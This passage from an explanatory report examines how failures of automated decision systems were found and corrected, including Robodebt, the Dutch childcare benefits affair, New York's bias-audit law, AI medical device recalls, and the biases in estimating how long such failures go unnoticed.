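A separate ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might be unlawful, because the law required officials to consider a person's actual income in each fortnight. Its policy staff warned that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the Royal Commission's account of how the government approved the plan. In February 2015 a briefing informed Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison approved further work on it on February 20. By March 3, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal which said that no legislation was needed. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the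 method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on March 25 as part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

Recipients who disputed their debts could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed decisions by government departments. Tribunal members had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by May 30, 2017, according to the Federal Court of Australia. In five of them, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, explained in detail why the method was unlawful. A minister in a later government said in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Carney gave the first of these decisions on March 8, 2017.

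The government neither stopped averaging nor appealed. An appeal would have let a court settle the question for everyone. Without an appeal, each successful claimant avoided a debt, but the government kept sending the same demands to other people.

By the end of 2016 the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an investigation. The department paused the scheme. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with legislation and policy, and the department resumed it.

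The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. At first they failed to mention the 2014 legal advice. They later handed it over with new advice from 2017 and claimed that the older advice concerned a different plan. The plan was the same, and the officials withheld the lawyers' 2014 instructions, which would have shown this. The Commission also found that the 2017 advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. The Ombudsman's investigation therefore made matters worse for a time, because the government could cite a favourable report.

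Whiteford had also warned in 2017 about averaging. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls thinking at the time that the government "can't possibly have done that".

### The court case and the repayments

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. On November 27 the government conceded a test case brought by recipient Deanna Amato and agreed to a court declaration that her debt was invalid. That month it also stopped raising debts based only on averages. The law firm Gordon Legal had filed a class action eight days before the declaration.

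The Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to cancel the debts and return the money. It had refunded A$707.9 million by the time of the class action's first settlement, which added A$112 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

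The A$1.763 billion in unlawful demands includes some money that people did owe, because some recipients had been overpaid. The government argued in court that it could keep money from these recipients even though its method was invalid. When officials recalculated some debts from payslips, they found that about 13,000 people had paid more than they owed, while others owed at least as much as they had paid.

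### What the Royal Commission added

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022, nearly three years after the scheme ended. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) puts the commission's budget at about A$30 million. The Commonwealth produced more than 958,000 documents for it, and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

The final report of Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission, published in July 2023, concluded that income averaging was flawed from the start and often gave inaccurate results. Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it then.

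By then averaging was no longer in dispute, but much of the evidence about what ministers and officials had known was new. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. Given a choice between a conspiracy and a blunder, Murphy wrote, "one should usually choose a stuff up". The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen.

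These documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office. Such a claim requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or recklessly ignored that possibility, and also knew of or ignored the risk of harm. In June 2026 the court set aside the first settlement orders and approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, in addition to the original A$112 million. Up to A$475 million of the new money is for the claimants and their litigation funder, and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. The last individual payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

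The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern the failures of oversight. It proposed giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and releasing algorithms and business rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also called for publishing important first-instance tribunal decisions on social security, legally requiring officials to assist the Ombudsman, and giving the Ombudsman a further power to obtain information.

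### Findings on individuals

A separate taskforce examined whether public servants had broken their code of conduct. SBS reported that the taskforce found breaches by twelve people but named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. According to SBS, it reversed that decision after its inspector found that its head, Paul Brereton, had engaged in misconduct by not stepping back sufficiently from a matter involving an official he had ties to.

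In findings published in March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison for not asking why the legal warning had disappeared, and so allowing Cabinet to be misled, but that finding concerned his responsibility as a minister and did not depend on corruption.

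The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody for prosecution over Robodebt, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of its best evidence consisted of admissions that prosecutors could not use. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption body can force witnesses to answer questions that might incriminate them, which helps it find out what happened. In exchange, the law keeps those answers out of a criminal case against the witnesses, which makes it harder to punish anyone.

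### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality.

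Accounts differ on how much the model decided. *AI as Normal Technology* states that no human could override the model's decisions, while BTW Media says that the model's selection of an application was not a final decision. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that a civil servant had to review high-scoring applications but received no information about why the model had scored them that way.

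Under the rules, a small mistake could leave a parent with a ruinous debt. DutchNews (2023) reported that officials treated parents as fraudsters over minor errors, such as sending in documents late. For years the authority also took an all-or-nothing approach to repayment. If a parent had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the costs, the authority could demand the full €10,000 back. Even a perfectly accurate model would have flagged this parent, because her application did contain an error. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this harsh reading of the law until 2019.

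The authority suspected some of the parents without using the model. In 2014 it stopped the allowances of more than 200 families while investigating one childminding agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, took up their cases, and the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of them in August 2017. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then pressed the government for information. An estimated 26,000 to 30,000 parents were wrongly accused, but this total is not a count of the model's false alarms because it includes parents who came under suspicion in other ways.

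The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated how the tax authority had used information about nationality and announced its results in *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*. The tax authority should have deleted its data on dual nationality in January 2014, but in May 2018 it still held this data on about 1.4 million people. The regulator also objected to the tax authority using nationality as an indicator in its risk model and to select people for investigation. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

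These findings show that the authority used nationality illegally, but not how often the model was wrong or how much a second nationality changed a typical score. A privacy regulator can rule against the use of a forbidden input without measuring its effect on anyone, much as the Arkansas judge could strike down a care formula without testing it.

The Dutch parliament held two inquiries. The first published its report, *Unprecedented injustice*, in December 2020. It found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all contributed to the wrongful treatment of parents accused of childcare fraud, according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

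According to the Dutch House of Representatives (2024), that report described what had happened but not how it could have happened, so the House commissioned a second inquiry into how the government combats fraud. This inquiry covered some 30 years. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), it concluded that the government had acted illegally, that politicians and the press had created a hype about fraud, and that the same thing could happen again. Both inquiries focused mostly on laws and institutions. The all-or-nothing rule is more useful than the model's design for judging whether a better-trained model would have spared the parents.

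### New York City's bias audits

Both affairs came to light through complaints from people the systems had already harmed. New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to find problems earlier. Since July 5, 2023, employers that use an automated tool to screen people for jobs in the city must have the tool independently audited for bias before first using it and every year after that. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Penalties start at $500.

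The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. American regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum ratio. A program that advanced candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1.

In *Null Compliance (2024)*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers may still have complied with the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law lets employers judge for themselves whether a tool is covered, so an employer can decide that its software only assists recruiters and publish nothing. The paper calls this "null compliance" because an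 outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools in general may have ratios that high, but an employer with a poor result also has good reasons to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about tools without one. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, on a related study of the law, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find the audits or use them.

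The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, according to Langley.

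Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the auditors also criticised how the city took in complaints and how seldom it looked for violations itself. These faults compound each other, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them won't complain, however many employers ignore the law. The city has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

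### Public auditors and algorithms in use

Public auditors can examine AI systems themselves as well as how rules about them are enforced. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using. Only three met all its basic requirements, which included data quality, privacy, security and accountability. The auditors chose which algorithms to examine, so the audit did not depend on complaints. But nine is a small sample, and an algorithm could meet such requirements and still predict badly.

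An auditor also needs to know which systems exist. The New York State Comptroller returned to the subject in September 2026 with an audit of how New York City governs its own AI. The audit's criticisms included the city's reliance on its agencies to report what AI they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list helps, but it doesn't show how many tools the agencies left out. The Comptroller reviewed how the city managed AI and did not measure whether any particular tool worked. A year earlier, the Comptroller had found that New York State had no effective AI governance framework for its own agencies.

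### Powers, independence and timing

| | Audits under Local Law 144 | Standing watchdogs | Inquiries after a scandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The employer, every year | The watchdog, or someone who complains to it | A government or parliament |
| Access to evidence | What the employer or vendor supplies | Legal powers, but much depends on honest answers | Can compel documents and testimony |
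| Main threat to independence | The employer chooses and pays the auditor | Budgets, and reliance on the agency under investigation | Politicians decide whether to hold one and what it covers |
| Timing | Before use and yearly after that | At any time | After the harm is public |

The bodies with the strongest powers investigated last. An Australian Royal Commission in early 2017 could have demanded the 2014 legal advice and the instructions for it, and questioned the officials who wrote the Cabinet proposal. But an inquiry costing A$30 million would have been hard to justify while the government insisted that the scheme was lawful, and one was held only after an election changed the government. In the Netherlands, the difficulty was that members of parliament had to examine parliament's own conduct.

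An auditor under Local Law 144 examines a system at the right time but has to rely on what the client provides and measures only a few ratios. An ombudsman or a data protection authority can act while a system is still running, without a government commissioning it, but in the Robodebt case the officials under investigation controlled what the ombudsman saw.

### Do inquiries discover failures?

Inquiries arguably explain failures but seldom discover them. This is almost true by definition for inquiries set up after a scandal, since somebody has to reveal the scandal first. Recipients and tribunal members had identified the fault in Robodebt at least six years before the Royal Commission reported. In the Netherlands, the parents, their lawyer, the Ombudsman and journalists had all raised the problem before the parliamentary committees examined it. Britain began its public inquiry into Horizon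 only after the subpostmasters had won in court.

But inquiries find more than the claim suggests. The Royal Commission uncovered how officials had hidden the problem with averaging from Cabinet and the Ombudsman, though it was not the first to find that averaging was wrong. The concealment was a separate failure that the class action had not exposed despite a year of litigation. The discovery of this concealment led to a second settlement almost five times the size of the first.

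Permanent oversight bodies have a better record of finding faults in the systems themselves. Official reviewers in Rotterdam and Sweden criticised the fraud models used there years before journalists published their own tests. New York's state auditors found problems that the city had missed, though the students' study had already given reason to suspect them. The Swedish and New York reviewers checked records themselves, whereas the Australian Ombudsman relied on officials to explain a legal question.

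Even so, a watchdog's discovery has little effect if the operator can ignore it, as the Swedish agency did.

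## How long do failures go unnoticed?

The discovery and repair of a failure are worth timing separately because they can be years apart. The detection lag ends with the first public evidence of failure, and the correction lag runs from then until the system is repaired or withdrawn. For the Swedish benefits agency's model, the detection lag was about five years (2013 to 2018). The correction lag was at least six, because the agency was still using the model six years after official reviewers had criticised it.

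### Choosing the dates

Both figures depend on which events one counts. Johnson and colleagues, who studied campaigns against algorithms, give a timeline for Tessa, a chatbot meant to help people cope with worries about food and their bodies. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, released it in February 2022. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the charity had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionize, and planned to send people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. Two days after that, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down.

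The detection lag is 15 months if counted from the chatbot's release, or five days if counted from NPR's report, when many more people had a reason to try it. The 15 months better measure how long users were at risk, while the five days show how quickly critics can find a fault once they look for it. Even 15 months may overstate the time at risk, because a fault introduced in an update puts people at risk only from then on, and outsiders seldom know when that was.

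The end date is also a choice, because the date a failure became public doesn't show when the operator learned of it. In May 2019 Jordan launched Takaful, a program that uses an algorithm to allocate cash to poor families. Human Rights Watch published an investigation of it four years later, in June 2023. But the agency in charge had told Human Rights Watch in October 2022 that it had already changed the algorithm, after people complained that the way it set payments was arbitrary and confusing. So the agency knew of a problem at least eight months before the investigation appeared.

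### Recalls of medical devices

Some of the best data on how long failures go unnoticed comes from medical devices, because the FDA publishes the dates when it authorised each device and when any recall took place. In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that the FDA considers to break the laws it enforces. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed the 903 AI devices whose documents Windecker and colleagues had read. By the end of August 2024, companies had recalled 43 of them. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months, and the middle half of the recalls came after 263 to 1,092 days. Hospitals may start using a device months after its authorisation, so the time from first use to recall was probably somewhat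 shorter.

The researchers also searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries for signs of trouble. They found nothing in either source for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some records because they matched them by device and manufacturer name. Even so, a hospital that relied on these public reports would often have had no warning.

Companies recalled devices that had no clinical study about three times as often as devices that had one. The gap was much smaller once the researchers allowed for other differences between the devices.

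| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated risk of recall within a year, for a typical device | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% | 1.2% to 12.7% |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% | 1.6% to 16.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% | 1.6% to 19.2% |

The estimates in the last two columns are for a North American radiology device that combines software with equipment and has no reported problems. Such combinations had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software sold alone, so hardware may account for part of the raw gap. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information about clinical studies raises the risk of recall. They estimate that it multiplies the rate by 1.39, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no effect. They counted a factor as raising the risk if there was at least an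 80% probability that it did, which is a fairly low threshold.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found a stronger link in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for whether the device included hardware, which may be why the two results differ.

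Lee and colleagues counted 60 recalled devices among 950 AI devices in November 2024. Some had been recalled more than once, and 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance. That is about double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. They suggest that the route may let early failures through. But an early recall also means that the fault was found early, which is better for patients than finding the same fault years later. The share of early recalls also depends on the devices' ages, because a device cleared less than a year before the count could only have had an early recall.

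Newer devices have had less time to be recalled. A survival estimate accounts for this by comparing the recalls in each period after clearance with only the devices that researchers could follow for that long. By this method, 3.4% of devices are recalled within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. Nearly six in ten of the devices recalled within five years therefore have their first recall after the first year.

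Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too fast. Another possibility is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault. If so, some devices have clean records only because few doctors use them.

Failures also took a long time to correct. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A company may send out a repair well before its recall is formally closed, so these figures could overstate how long hospitals kept using faulty devices.

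*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) looked at causes rather than timing. Software design was the recorded cause of 42% of 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices. In another 23%, the company knew something was wrong but was still investigating the cause, compared with 9% for the other devices. Some of those recalls may just have been recent.

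All three studies leave out failures in which a device does what its documents promise but doesn't help patients, because the company may have no reason to recall it. They also can't include fixes that companies release as ordinary software updates.

### Incidents in the news

Three public databases collect reports of harm caused by AI systems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged them into a list of 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. For records with both the date the harm began and the date under which a database listed the incident, the median gap was 117 days. The middle half of the gaps ran from 5 to 485 days.

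These gaps are shorter than the times to recall partly because they start later, when the harm occurs. Suppose a car's driver-assistance software is in use for three years before it causes a crash, and newspapers report the crash the next day. The gap from harm to report is one day, but the detection lag, counted from first use, is three years.

The databases also overrepresent failures that are easy to see. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that the databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. Unlike a crash, an error in a benefits formula that slightly underpays thousands of people has no single date or place, and it may never enter a database.

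The number of entries also cannot show whether detection is improving. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish three causes of an increase: more harm per use, more use, and more reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) makes the same distinction and proposes that experts judge whether a type of harm is rare, expanding or endemic, instead of relying on counts.

In a case study, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The twelve entries for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. Only six of the twelve were about individual people. Others described many conversations at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Nearly all the conversations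 in the 2025 estimate were therefore reported only in entries that described many at once.

### How campaigns against algorithms end

Recalls and news reports give a date for a failure but include little about what happens between the first complaint and the end of a system. Johnson and colleagues reconstructed that sequence for their 40 campaigns. They read three incident databases, asked experts and activists for further cases, and searched for campaigns outside the United States, where 16 of the 40 took place. They stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new themes.

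They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat:

- Discovery: outsiders learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm.
- Diagnosis: critics gather evidence, for example by testing the algorithm or requesting records.
- Dissemination: they take the evidence to the press, politicians or social media.
- Dialogue: the owner responds, often by first denying the problem.
- Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature decides whether to repair the algorithm, end it or leave it alone.
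- Death: the owner stops using it and deals, or fails to deal, with its past decisions.

Detection lag includes the time taken to discover a failure and much of the time taken to diagnose it. Correction lag includes most of the remaining time. Use of a system ended most slowly when a court or regulator forced it to end, and fastest after widely seen criticism. In 2020, British exam boards used an algorithm to set school-leavers' grades, then withdrew the grades a week after announcing them because students protested. A Korean company took its chatbot Lee-Luda offline 20 days after launch, when users complained about its hateful remarks.

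Publicity probably sped up these decisions, but the cases also differ in other ways. Chatbot users know they are talking to a chatbot and can post its answers, and the company can switch it off without replacing it. A family under investigation because of a risk score may not know about the score, and an agency that drops a care formula needs another way to set everyone's hours of care. Johnson and colleagues list all these factors, but 40 hand-picked cases are too few to separate the effect of publicity from the rest.

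The exam boards also regraded everyone, while few other owners corrected their systems' past decisions. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not review rejected applications again and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations, so the correction lag for those people continues even though the systems are no longer used.

Organisations don't always drop an AI system to correct a harm, either. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) points out that Johnson and colleagues concentrate on algorithms already in use that their owners dropped because of harm. Organisations also abandon AI systems because they cost too much, perform badly or attract few users, often before launch. Plainfield's police, for example, had hardly used their crime-prediction software.

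### Twelve cases compared

The table brings together cases from the research, lawsuits and inquiries described so far, in order of detection lag.

| System | First use | First public evidence of failure | Who found it | Detection lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | 2009 | Subpostmasters and a magazine | 10 years | A court ruled against the Post Office in 2019 |
| COMPAS in Broward County | 2008 | 2016 | Journalists | 8 years | The vendor went on selling it |
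| Impact Pro | 2013 or earlier | 2019 | Academic researchers | 6 years or more | The vendor worked on a correction |
| PredPol in Plainfield | 2018 or earlier | 2023 | Journalists | 5 years or more | The police had already stopped using it |
| Swedish benefits model | 2013 | 2018 | Government inspectorate | 5 years | The agency still used it in 2024 |
| Rotterdam fraud model | 2017 | 2021 | City auditors | 4 years | The city suspended it in 2021 |
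| Epic sepsis model | 2017 or 2018 | 2021 | Researchers at a hospital that used it | 3 to 4 years | Epic released a new version in 2022, but many hospitals kept the old one |
| Allegheny screening tool | 2016 | 2018 | Its developers | 2 years | The developers corrected their test and the county kept the tool |
| MiDAS in Michigan | 2013 | 2015 | Claimants and a union | 18 months | The agency ended fully automatic findings in 2015 |
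| Robodebt | 2015 | 2016 | Recipients | 18 months or less | The government stopped averaging in 2019 |
| Arkansas home care | 2016 | 2016 | Recipients and their lawyers | Under 1 year | A court struck it down in 2018 |
| Idaho care budgets | 2011 or earlier | 2012 | Recipients and their lawyers | Unknown | A court struck it down in 2016 |

This section leaves out several known systems. Nobody has shown publicly that nH Predict, Workday's software or Houston's teacher scores give wrong results, and Oregon dropped its child welfare tool without a published test. In the Dutch childcare affair, early criticism was about how officials treated families, so it is hard to date the first evidence against the risk model.

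The median of the 11 known detection lags is four years. The dates are rough, and some depend on how much proof one requires. For Michigan, Arkansas and Idaho, the table uses the date of the first lawsuit, when people had shown what happened to them but nobody had measured an error rate. The lag for Michigan's MiDAS would be more than three years instead of 18 months if it were measured to the date the agency's own error rates became public.

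In Michigan, Australia and Arkansas, where the lags were short, the system took money or care from people who could see that it was wrong. Someone who gets a demand for a debt she doesn't owe can tell without statistics that something has failed. Most of the failures that took longer to notice, including that of COMPAS, became visible only when someone compared the results of hundreds or thousands of people.

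Horizon is the main exception. Subpostmasters knew that their accounts were wrong, but the Post Office insisted that the software was sound, and ten years passed before a few of their stories were published together.

Early detection did not always lead to quick correction. Robodebt ran for about three more years after the public criticism of 2016, while the Australian government kept insisting that the scheme was lawful. Rotterdam suspended its model in the same year that auditors warned about it, and its officials accepted that they could not rule out bias.

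### Failures nobody has found yet

A table like this can only include failures that someone has found. If a model went into use in 2017 and nobody notices its fault until 2031, the lag will be 14 years, but we can't enter it yet. The longest lags are the most likely to be missing, so the average of the known lags is too low.

The size of the error can be worked out for an invented case. Suppose that many faulty systems launch on the same day and that the average detection lag is $m = 5$ years. Suppose also that the lags follow an exponential distribution, which means that a fault that is still hidden has the same chance of coming to light next month however old it is. After $t$ years, the share of faults that people have found is

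$$1 - e^{-t/m},$$

and the average lag among those is

$$m - \frac{t\,e^{-t/m}}{1-e^{-t/m}}.$$

An observer who looks three years after launch sees 45% of the failures, with an average lag of 1.35 years. That is about a quarter of the true average of five years, so treating the known cases as typical would badly underestimate the lag. After ten years, the observer would see 86% of the failures, with an average lag of 3.4 years.

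Real systems launch at different times, and most AI medical devices are recent. The FDA's list grew from 691 devices in July 2023 to 903 at the end of August 2024. If the additions were all newly authorised, almost a quarter of the devices that Ren and colleagues followed had been authorised for little more than a year at most. The median of 458 days is therefore likely to rise as these devices age, even if manufacturers get no slower at finding faults.

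The survival estimate of Lee and colleagues corrects for devices that researchers could follow only briefly. It cannot distinguish a sound device from one with an unnoticed fault, because neither has been recalled. Suppose that three years after 1,000 systems launch, the public knows of 45 failures. If the lags from launch to discovery are exponentially distributed, there could be 100 faulty systems with an average lag of five years, or 47 with an average lag of one year. The known failures would have taken an average of 1.35 years to discover in the first case and 0.84 years in the second. But an observer could use that difference to tell the two cases apart only if they already knew that the lags were exponential.

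The chance of discovering a failure can jump when a journalist obtains the data, as it did for COMPAS, or fall to nearly zero when an operator stops keeping the records needed to test for it. Some failures will never be found, and then there is no true average time to discovery to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded incidents as a lower limit on harm, and give no estimate when the plausible values for a harm span more than a factor of 100.

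### Cases chosen because they were scandals

Another bias works in the opposite direction, since the table tends to miss short lags. Its cases are well known because they did a lot of damage, and a failure does more damage the longer it lasts. If an agency notices within two weeks that its new formula is wrong and fixes it, there may be no lawsuit, inquiry or newspaper series.

This effect can be as large as the other one. Take the same exponential lags with an average of five years, and ignore the faults that are still hidden. If a failure's chance of becoming famous is proportional to its lag $L$, the average lag among famous failures is

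$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L^2]}{\mathbb{E}[L]} = \frac{2m^2}{m} = 2m,$$

or ten years, twice the true average. The assumption is too strong for some cases. Lee-Luda became notorious within three weeks because its answers were so offensive, and Tessa because of the argument over the helpline. But Horizon would be a much less famous case if the Post Office had admitted its bugs in 2001.

Both errors affect the four-year median in the table, and there is no reason to think they cancel out. The table shows that failures lasting several years have happened in different countries and kinds of institution, with simple formulas as well as machine learning, but it can't show how long a typical failure lasts. The medical device studies start from every device on the FDA's list, so they don't select cases because they became scandals, but they cover one field and count only failures that led to a recall.

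To avoid both biases, researchers could draw systems at random from a complete list, test each one, and look up when it went into use. They would then find unreported failures and know how old they were. Most fields have no complete list. The FDA has one for medical devices, but researchers would still need access to the software and to patient records at the hospitals that use it.

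## Why did the organisations using the systems not find the failures themselves?

Operators had the scores, the case files and the staff who used the systems every day, while outside investigators spent years trying to get access to these. Yet in nine of the twelve cases compared above, people outside both the operator and the vendor produced the first public evidence of failure. Operators rarely publish the faults they find, so they are probably better at finding faults than the known cases suggest. But often the operator's own records could not have revealed the fault, or staff saw signs of it that nobody followed up.

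### Missing outcomes

If a judge detains a defendant who was predicted to commit a crime, nobody can find out whether he would have committed one if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision to detain or release determines which outcomes anyone can record.

Suppose a score marks 200 defendants as high risk, and the vendor says police would arrest half of them again if the court released them. The judge detains 180 and releases 20, and police arrest 2 of the 20. If none of the 180 would have been arrested after release, the true rate for the whole group is 2 in 200, or 1%. If all of them would have been, it is 182 in 200, or 91%. The court's records are consistent with any rate in that range, so the court can't use them to check the vendor's 50%.

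The 10% rate among the released defendants is a poor estimate of the rate among the others, because the judge probably chose those 20 for reasons that the court's data don't include, such as a relative's offer to take them in. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range for an algorithm's performance when the decision-maker knows things the data leave out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) reports that standard statistical corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from.

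The decision also determines which errors an organisation can see. A court can't tell which of the defendants it detained could have been safely released, but it hears about those it wrongly released. If it learned only from the errors it could see, it would become stricter. A fraud office has the opposite problem, because it investigates the people it flags and learns nothing about the rest. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that child protection agencies can observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families they investigate. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on the same problem in medical testing, hiring, lending and financial auditing.

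Researchers have found ways to fill in some of the missing outcomes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes how Jon Kleinberg and co-authors used the random assignment of bail cases to judges. Lenient judges released some of the kinds of defendants whom strict judges detained, so the lenient judges' records showed what happened when such defendants were released. For people whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to try a range of assumptions.

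A fraud office can more simply investigate some people at random, as the Swedish benefits agency did with about 1,000 claims. Organisations can also use an outcome that someone else records. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomized trial of a child protection score with 4,681 cases. They measured the results in Colorado hospital records, which covered children whether or not the agency had investigated their families. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% when social workers had access to the score.

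### Data that confirm the prediction

Some operators do have data on outcomes, but the system has influenced it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime. Each week, software sends the city's only patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records ten crimes wherever it goes. District A starts with 12 recorded crimes and district B with 10. After ten weeks A has 112 and B still has 10, so when checked against police records, the software would seem to have picked the right district every time.

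Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove that this can happen in a mathematical model of such software. They also find that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop but don't remove it. If residents in each district report five more crimes a week, the totals after ten weeks are 162 in A and 60 in B, so A still appears to have nearly three times as much crime. The paper shows how to stop the loop by changing the data that go into the software, which a police department could do without seeing the vendor's code.

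*Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who found that PredPol's model flagged predominantly Black neighbourhoods as likely places for crime. New arrests there could then become training data. How strong this feedback loop is in a real city depends on how much of the data comes from patrols, which a proof about a model can't show. The same thing can happen outside policing. In Denmark, a placement in care counted as proof of the maltreatment that the score had predicted.

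### Staff who accept wrong advice

Many operators rely on their staff to catch a system's mistakes. Staff may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it.

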